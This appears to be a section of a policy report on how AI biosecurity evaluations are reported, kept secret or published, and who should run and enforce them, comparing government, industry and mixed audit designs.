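### The STREAM reporting standard

McCaslin and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for what AI developers should disclose about chemical and biological evaluations. They were concerned that company reports often don't contain enough information for outsiders to judge the quality of the tests. The standard has 28 criteria in six categories, which cover:

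- How the test relates to a real threat.
- How its authors wrote and graded it.
- What evaluators did to bring out the model's full abilities.
- How the model performed.
- How people or other comparison groups performed.
- What the developer concluded from the results.

Developers can use STREAM as a checklist when they write a report, and outsiders can use it to assess the report. It includes examples of what McCaslin and colleagues consider excellent reporting. The first version focuses on benchmarks, so it is less suited to laboratory trials with people.

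*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applied the standard to three company reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each report had useful details the others lacked, but all had gaps. Two common weaknesses were the lack of sample test material and incomplete descriptions of the test conditions.

Developers may have left out some sample questions because the real ones are hazardous or secret, but they can usually write a harmless question in the same style. Security is a poor reason to withhold details such as the number of attempts a model had, because they would rarely help an attacker.

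These companies wrote their reports before STREAM existed, and the models are now several generations old, so the comparison is weak evidence about reporting in late 2026. A high mark on STREAM also wouldn't mean that a test was valid, because a developer can describe a bad test completely, though a complete description would let readers see that the test was bad. McCaslin and colleagues invite regulators to use and revise the standard. CAISI could use it with little effort by asking for a completed checklist whenever it tests a model with a developer.

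### The unpublished US testing framework

The White House finished its voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 and apparently still hasn't published it as of early December. Order 14409 doesn't require it to keep the framework secret. The order classifies only the tests of hacking ability and the threshold for coverage, and policymakers had expected to see the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A White House official responded that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that only selected companies would know the details.

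Outsiders have since obtained very little. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act, a case Hale (2026) reported on September 3 in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. A week later the framework was still unpublished, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The government then gave Protect Democracy 132 pages of records, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, described the framework as only "very partly" revealed. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration later declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the group.

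The strongest reasons for secrecy apply to only part of such a document. Publishing the hacking tests could spoil them, and some details could help attackers. A timetable, a list of responsible officials or a procedure for challenging a decision seems much harder to misuse. Five senators requested these, among other things, in an August letter from the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), and asked whether independent experts could take part in the testing.

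Secrecy has commercial effects too. The senators warned that if the government could restrict American models under secret rules, developers might delay releases and customers might choose Chinese models. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy favors the large companies that have seen the text. Open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, and a coalition from the left and right wants the White House to publish the text.

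The harm to open-source developers may be limited for now, because the framework excludes open models. A small company building a closed model could be worse off. Axios reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". A large company with staff at the White House meetings could ask what the term meant.

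The framework appears to cover only hacking, so publishing it would tell the public little about biosecurity evaluations. The framework matters more as a precedent, because if officials later extended the arrangement to biology, university laboratories would probably be even less likely than small companies to learn the rules.

### CAISI's halt in publishing reports

Until mid-2026, CAISI regularly published reports on AI models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in May the Commerce Department removed from its website a section about the center's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and that in June the administration stopped the center from publishing its model assessments. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, summarizing a Wall Street Journal report, named National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of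 the officials who gave the instruction. His office also sent the letter refusing Protect Democracy's request for key documents. The center was expected to continue testing models internally and working with other agencies.

Members of both parties objected. In a June letter, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers and that earlier reports had warned businesses about security weaknesses in Chinese models. In August, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the Commerce Department to justify blocking the reports. Khanna (2026) also complained that the center had stopped publishing findings about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the AI Action Plan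 had directed it to study them and publish its evaluations as appropriate. He requested an answer by September 1.

The halt wasn't complete. On July 8, the center published CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on a Chinese model. Later that month it released the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), about another Chinese model. NIST's list of the center's news also includes an item on GLM-5.3, which came out in August, as well as guidance on AI incidents and the November draft on measuring uplift.

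The center can evidently still publish methods and some findings about Chinese models, so ABC News' statement in November that it "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad. The public lacks results for American models, a problem that predates the June instruction. NIST lists no full evaluation of an American model after the joint test of o1 in December 2024, which also seems to be the last time the government published its own biology results for an American model.

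The government had a reasonable case for keeping some of these results private. Developers might not hand over unreleased models if they expected every weakness to become public, and even UK AISI withheld its biology findings in 2024. But Scale published its DualChem results, which shows that a project with the center can release results without obvious harm. If only the private partner is free to publish, though, that partner decides which results the public sees.

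The rule also prevents outsiders from telling a good result from a suppressed one. ABC News reports that some critics fear the administration could alter or mute the center's findings to please the industry. There is no public evidence that this has happened. Publishing a short summary after every test would make the suspicion easier to dispel, because outsiders would notice if one were missing.

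### A classified threshold

Under Order 14409, the public can't know how good at hacking a model must be before the government wants to test it. The director of the National Security Agency decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers. According to Axios, companies want to know whether models still in development are likely to qualify.

Officials have two plausible reasons for keeping thresholds secret. A precise threshold could reveal which attacks the government is least able to stop, and a developer that knew the threshold could adjust its model to score just below it. But the second reason applies mainly to the test questions and scoring. Driving examiners publish the skills they test and the number of mistakes they allow without letting learners memorize the route.

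No comparable government threshold for biology is publicly known. If officials write one, there will be a strong case for publishing its general terms, because they set how much harm the public should tolerate and whom a model may help. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish their thresholds, so outsiders can compare and criticize them, which would be harder to do with a secret government threshold. Officials could still restrict the scenarios and questions used to apply the threshold.

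The Federation of American Scientists proposes independent checks on the secret parts of the cyber process. The Defense Department would choose federally funded research centers to assess the standards. These centers already have secure facilities and relevant staff, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decisions. NIST would publish the criteria for becoming a "trusted partner" with early access to models.

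This would take more time and money, and a center that relies on defense contracts might hesitate to criticize the agencies that fund it. It would still be better than having the same agency set the threshold, apply it and check its own work. For biology, the assessors would also need public health experts, whom a cybersecurity center is unlikely to employ.

### Public summaries with restricted annexes

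The five senators asked the administration for an unclassified reply, "with a classified annex if necessary". Evaluators could report biosecurity results in the same way. A public summary would cover which model was tested, the kind of test, how long evaluators had, whether the safeguards were on, the broad findings and what the developer changed. The annex would contain the questions, the model's answers and the detailed scenarios.

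SecureBio's account of testing GPT-6.2 Astra shows that a summary can be informative without being dangerous. Readers can understand that the outside test found a weakness, and that OpenAI fixed it before release, without seeing the hazardous requests.

Whoever writes the summary also decides what goes in the annex, so an agency could move an embarrassing result there and call it sensitive. Someone independent has to read both parts and say publicly whether the summary is fair. In the United States, congressional staff with security clearances or a federally funded research center could do this, though a congressional office may lack the biologists. When several countries run a test together, a partner institute could check the summary.

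Delaying publication can also help. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends that developers publish a policy for disclosing flaws, including how researchers should report them to the company and the public. An evaluator could tell the developer first, allow a fixed period for repairs and then publish a general description. This works for a flaw in a filter on a company's servers, which the company can fix within days. But people can keep using the old version of an open-weight model indefinitely, so some details of its flaws may have to stay in the annex permanently.

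## The case for government leadership and the case for industry leadership

Writing a biosecurity evaluation, running it, paying for it and deciding what happens after a bad result are separate jobs that can be split between government and industry. People who argue about which of the two should "lead" usually treat them as a single job. Most of the usual arguments for either side support giving it one of these jobs but don't support giving it the others.

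### The case for government leadership

Government agencies have threat information that companies can't get. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guidance relied on these agencies for information about malicious actors. Without it, a company may test for threats that no actual attacker poses.

An agency can share what it knows without leading evaluations. The National Nuclear Security Administration did this when it helped Anthropic build a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons. Government needs to run a test itself only when the threat is too secret to describe even to a company's cleared staff, or when the test questions would reveal the threat. Such cases probably exist in biology, but they are unlikely to make up most of the testing.

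Companies also have an interest in passing their own tests, which is a better argument for taking control of the tests away from them. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, a Harvard report from August 2026, argues that developers bear only part of the social cost of releasing an unsafe model too early. They will therefore tend to adopt restraints that suit them commercially, which may be weaker than the public needs.

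An Anthropic trial from early 2025 shows how much discretion a company has. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a paper from the think tank CSIS, reports that the trial set 80% as the score at which a model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. One employee scored 91% with help from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the average was below 80%. Anthropic moved to its next level of safeguards only with a later model. The average is a defensible measure, and Anthropic itself published the 91% score. But the company both ran the trial and decided which figure counted, and the U.S. AI Safety Institute had recommended paying particular attention to the best performers.

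Companies also have reasons to be careful, including the risk of lawsuits and damage to their reputations. OpenAI and Anthropic have both strengthened safeguards before anyone proved it was necessary. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer's judgment is careful or just convenient for the developer. This is a good reason for someone else to run or check the tests, but that doesn't have to be a government, since governments have their own interests. The Belfer Center describes the Trump administration as seeing AI development as a race against adversaries, and officials who think this way may not want to hear that the leading American model is dangerous.

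The other main argument is that if every developer writes its own test, customers and officials can't tell which model is riskier. In August, SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argued for standard tests because two models' scores are comparable only if evaluators use the same test with the same setup. An agency could write the standard, or run the tests itself on models from competing companies.

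The danger is standardizing too early. The Belfer Center warns that a standard written before the risks are well understood may be too weak to help, or so strict that smaller companies can't meet it. Established firms can also put more people and money into the drafting. Biology benchmarks have become outdated fast enough to make this a practical problem. LAB-Bench was a sensible choice for the government's tests in late 2024. If Congress had required it that year, developers would probably still be reporting LAB-Bench scores now, with official approval, even if the scores no longer distinguished one leading model from another.

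Some reporting requirements are safe to standardize early because they will still apply to next year's tests. For example, a report should state how many attempts a model had and whether its safeguards were on. Test questions and pass marks go out of date much faster, so an agency that adopts them could attach an expiry date, after which they lapse unless someone decides to keep them.

Comparable results can also come from outside government. SecureBio researchers ran one benchmark on 52 models without an official mandate. They couldn't have required developers to submit unreleased models, but no US agency has a general power to do that either. The Belfer Center thinks comprehensive oversight would need new legislation, and notes that a later administration can revise or rescind requirements that Congress hasn't put into law.

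Agencies can also be slow and short of money, as CAISSI is. A poorly resourced regulator may come to depend on the expertise of the companies it regulates, and its staff may hope to work for them later. This is partly why the Belfer Center prefers other designs to direct government regulation, though it thinks regulation may be better than no framework at all. More money would help with expertise and probably with speed, but it wouldn't protect an agency from political direction.

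### CAISSI's reporting line

The Associated Press reported on November 8, 2026, that officials had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to an office of the White House. Its sources were two former officials, who spoke anonymously to avoid repercussions for people still working there. The White House didn't respond to specific questions about the center.

Signs of this had appeared in October. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed an account in The Information of a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center about six months earlier. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce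 Department and said the center's leaders needed to be closer to the White House's decisions on AI.

Critics worry that the White House might politicize decisions on subjects such as bioweapons and soften the center's findings. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the AP that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would do this work. Defenders of the arrangement think being closer to the president could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

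A small center without a permanent director could use a powerful sponsor, and its findings are more useful if they reach the people who make decisions. But Kratsios also attended the December meeting at which six companies agreed on dates for carrying out the White House accord, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). If the plan went ahead, the center's leaders would take a bad result about an American model to Kratsios, who deals with its developer, and to Cairncross, who was reportedly among the officials who told the center to stop publishing its assessments.

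The change is smaller than it may sound, because CAISI already belonged to a department run by a cabinet member and never had the independence of, for example, a central bank.

Political pressure could also make findings harsher. Khanna wrote to Lutnick in August that many people blamed Collin Burns's removal as director on the administration's hostility toward Anthropic, where Burns had worked. A company that is out of favor may fear an unfair result. Khanna also asked the department to justify the removal of both directors (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026).

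Congress could make political pressure less effective by giving the center's director a fixed term. It could also require the center to publish a summary of each evaluation by a set date, unless a named official gives a signed reason for withholding it. Neither measure would cost much, and the center could still brief the White House under both.

### The case for industry leadership

Developers know their own models best, and the Belfer Center, which is critical of self-regulation, agrees that they understand the technology better than government can. A team that has tested a model for months will usually find its full abilities faster than an outside team. But a company can share this knowledge with an outside evaluator, as OpenAI did with SecureBio, and an agency can share what it knows about threats.

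Companies also employ many of the specialists and can pay them more than governments can. This is a strong argument for industry leadership when the specialists are AI engineers, but a weaker one when they are virologists or threat analysts, because even the leading companies rely on outsiders for much of that work.

Speed is a more convincing advantage of industry leadership. When SecureBio found a weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI supplied a corrected version within about a week, which no agency could have done. But a company that fixes a model quickly is also in a hurry to release it, so it isn't the best judge of whether the fix is good enough.

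Developers can also see how people use their models, which is how Anthropic found scientists using Claude for worrying research. No agency has comparable records, and many customers would object if one did. But each company sees only its own platform and chooses what to tell others. Requiring companies to report serious cases to an agency would spread the knowledge without giving the agency everyone's conversations.

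SecureBio complains that outside testers' access varies between developers, that companies often set the scope of the tests themselves, and that nothing ensures they act on the findings. It proposes that government require independent evaluations, which would bring it business. But it also depends on developers for access and some of its income, which would be a reason not to criticize them.

Scope may be the most important of these complaints because a reader can easily miss it. A company could ask an evaluator to test only whether a model helps novices with well-known threats. Even if the evaluator does this competently, the public might take good results to mean that the model is also safe in experts' hands.

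Industry leadership also makes little sense for many biological AI models, which often come from universities. A small laboratory's model will often go untested unless the government tests it. CSIS recommends that CAISI lead evaluations of the most advanced biological models, including noncommercial ones, with support from the TRAINS Taskforce and the international network of AI safety institutes.

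Not all AI companies ask to be in charge. In June, Fortune (2026) quoted Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, as saying that safety frameworks should come "through democratic institutions, informed by technical expertise". OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the government's testing center more money and support. CSIS notes that Vice President J.D. Vance has urged skepticism when large technology companies call for regulation, because they can bear compliance costs that would crush a startup. His concern is fair when obligations are expensive, but public funding for a testing center costs startups almost nothing.

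### Researchers who doubt the risk

Both cases assume that AI models could add enough biological risk to justify evaluating them, which some researchers have doubted. Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules* reported on a debate in August 2024 at which Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, rejected the impression that AI makes producing biological weapons easy. She called the process "very complex, very complicated" and wanted a better understanding of what biological AI models can do before governments regulated them.

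Her view has some historical support. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to develop biological weapons in the 1990s and failed, despite a budget in the millions of dollars and some highly educated members. CSIS uses the same case to make nearly the opposite point, noting that fewer than two dozen technical members completed many of the steps, whereas the state programs of the Second World War had employed thousands of people. The Active Site trial of novices was too small to settle the question.

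Other doubts from 2024 look weaker now. Axios reported that year that experts from OpenAI, RAND and elsewhere thought the language models of the time didn't increase the risk, partly because there wasn't enough data to train them. In February 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Two months later, researchers found that o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Those models are now several generations old. Skeptics can no longer argue that models lack the knowledge, but written tests do little to answer the argument that the physical work is difficult.

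People who want evidence before rules can also want more evaluations, since evaluations are one of the main ways to get that evidence. In *Science*, Anita Cicero of Johns Hopkins and her co-authors wrote that developers' commitments to evaluate models were "important but cannot stand alone". They asked governments to evaluate models before release if they were trained on large amounts of biological data or on especially sensitive data.

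Cicero and Ouagrham-Gormley may disagree less about testing than about what should follow from it. A government could require tests of a few models and attach no automatic consequences for the first year or two. This would produce the evidence skeptics want, at some cost to the laboratories involved. It would work poorly if an early test found something alarming, because officials would have to improvise a response.

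### Four mixed designs

Several proposals divide the work between government and others. The table compares three of them with the auditors that companies promised under the White House accord.

| Design | Who sets the test | Who runs it | Who pays | Who decides what follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed private auditors | Government sets the safety goals, and auditors choose methods using public technical standards | Auditors with a government license | Developers, without choosing their auditor | Auditors, who can impose requirements and fines |
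| Federally funded research centers | A government agency | The centers, as independent assessors | Government | Government agencies |
| Purchasing condition with liability protection | Technical bodies and researchers | Independent evaluators | Left open, but probably developers | Government as a customer, and the developer for everyone else |
| Auditors under the accord | Mostly the company | The company, with an outside auditor checking its controls | The company | The company, overseen by a committee of its board |

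The Belfer Center prefers licensed private auditors, a model that the economist Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark proposed. Government-appointed experts would check the auditors' work. The design makes good use of scarce expertise, because auditors could pay experts more than a government agency could. Its obvious weakness is a conflict of interest, which the center compares to the role of credit rating agencies in the 2008 financial crisis. Those agencies earned fees from the companies whose securities they rated, and gave high ratings to many securities that later failed.

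The center proposes that developers fund the system without choosing their auditors or paying them directly. It would also restrict auditors from taking jobs at companies they had audited. These rules would remove much of the incentive to please a client, but they wouldn't increase the number of virologists who understand AI. If only two or three firms could do the work, government might hesitate to revoke a firm's license. Smaller developers would need lighter requirements, which the center suggests basing on a model's capabilities and the risks of its deployment.

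Federally funded research centers have less reason to please developers, because their agreements with government restrict outside work. The Federation of American Scientists proposed them as assessors for the hacking tests under Order 14409 and named MIT Lincoln Laboratory and a center run by the nonprofit MITRE among the candidates. The procedure would resemble the one the government already uses to approve cloud services.

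The named centers were chosen for their experience with AI and cybersecurity. For biology, the Department of Energy's national laboratories would be more natural candidates, since most are also federally funded research centers. But some have partnerships with AI companies, so an agency would have to check that a laboratory wasn't assessing its own partner.

SecureBio's proposal relies on incentives. Government would require an independent biological evaluation of any model it buys or deploys, and would offer some protection from lawsuits to developers that submit models for testing and address the risks found. The Belfer Center similarly proposes tying government purchases and limits on liability to certified compliance with technical standards. A purchasing rule affects only companies that want to sell to government, but legal protection could also attract developers that don't.

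That protection is valuable only if it covers harm that would otherwise cost the company money, so the public gives something up in return for the test, and gets a bad deal if the test is weak. The Belfer Center also considers making developers of higher-risk systems carry liability insurance. This would instead make companies pay for risk in advance, because insurers would charge more to those with poor safeguards. But insurers have almost no data for pricing the risk of an AI-assisted biological attack, and might refuse to cover one.

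Virginia is studying a related system in which developers could voluntarily submit their models to expert bodies and earn a seal of approval. A seal could influence customers, though those who want a helpful chatbot may not look for a biosecurity seal.

Of the four arrangements, the accord's auditing is the only one with a date, and the least defined. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the accord doesn't specify who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire a firm to check controls that the same firm had helped design. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these points out. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the AP reported in November that the administration hadn't said how it would monitor the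 companies.

An auditor may also know little about biology. The accord covers biological and chemical threats, but the December statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post describes the controls mainly as ways to keep models from accessing computer systems unexpectedly. A company that hired a cybersecurity firm could plausibly claim to have kept its promise.

### A serious finding four days before release

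Suppose that four days before a company plans to release a language model, an evaluator finds that the model, with its safeguards on, gives people with basic scientific training help that exceeds the threshold in the company's own policy. The company thinks the evaluator has overestimated how useful the answers are.

The closest real case, in June 2026, concerned hacking and came just after a release. Officials feared that users could get around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model. The government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with its order and no detailed explanation beforehand, according to a person close to the company cited in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's noncitizen employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said this forced it to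 turn off the models for everyone, according to Fortune (2026). The Commerce Department has since lifted the restrictions but can reimpose them.

Anthropic had already completed pre-release testing with the government, according to a source cited in Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* (2026). Much of the public account comes from people on the company's side, so officials may have had better reasons than they gave. Even so, the testing evidently didn't settle which weaknesses would justify withdrawing a model or how officials would raise a concern. SecureBio fears a similar improvised response in biology, where the danger is harder to measure.

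A licensed private auditor that found a problem shortly before a release would be in a fairly strong position, because it could require the developer to fix the problem without losing a client. But the developer might choose to release the model anyway and pay a fine later. The auditor would therefore need explicit power to delay the release, and the developer would need a way to appeal quickly, even over a weekend.

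A federally funded research center could give the most trustworthy second opinion, especially if the finding involved a secret threat profile. But adding an assessor takes time, and four days is very little. The agency receiving the opinion would also have limited choices. Under a voluntary agreement, it could ask the developer to wait, or it could look for another legal power, as the Commerce Department did in June.

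Under the purchasing design, the developer could still release the model to the public on Monday. It would risk losing government sales and its protection from lawsuits, and it would have a written warning on file that plaintiffs could use against it in court. This might stop a cautious company, but a bolder one might add a filter on Saturday and claim to have addressed the risk. Protection from lawsuits should therefore depend on the evaluator retesting the model and agreeing that the risk has been addressed.

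Under the accord, the outside auditor might not hear about the finding until much later, because its task is to assess whether the company's controls work. The internal team could take the problem to the board committee, which might well postpone the release. But the company would be settling a dispute about its own model, and outsiders might never learn of it. Desai argues that an evaluator must be able to stand by its evidence when a developer disputes a finding or tries to narrow the scope of the evaluation. That is hard for an auditor whose contract the developer can end.

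None of the four proposals fully specifies who would resolve a disputed biological finding in time. SecureBio acknowledges that policymakers would still have to decide who can declare that a model has crossed a threshold and what should happen next. One workable rule would be to automatically delay a model's release for perhaps two weeks after a serious finding. A second evaluator would check the finding, and a named official would decide if the two evaluators disagreed. The developer could use the time to repair the model. The delay would matter most for a model whose weights the company plans to publish, since it couldn't recall them. False alarms would cost companies money and delay customers' access to useful models, so the rule should apply only to findings that meet a definition agreed in advance.
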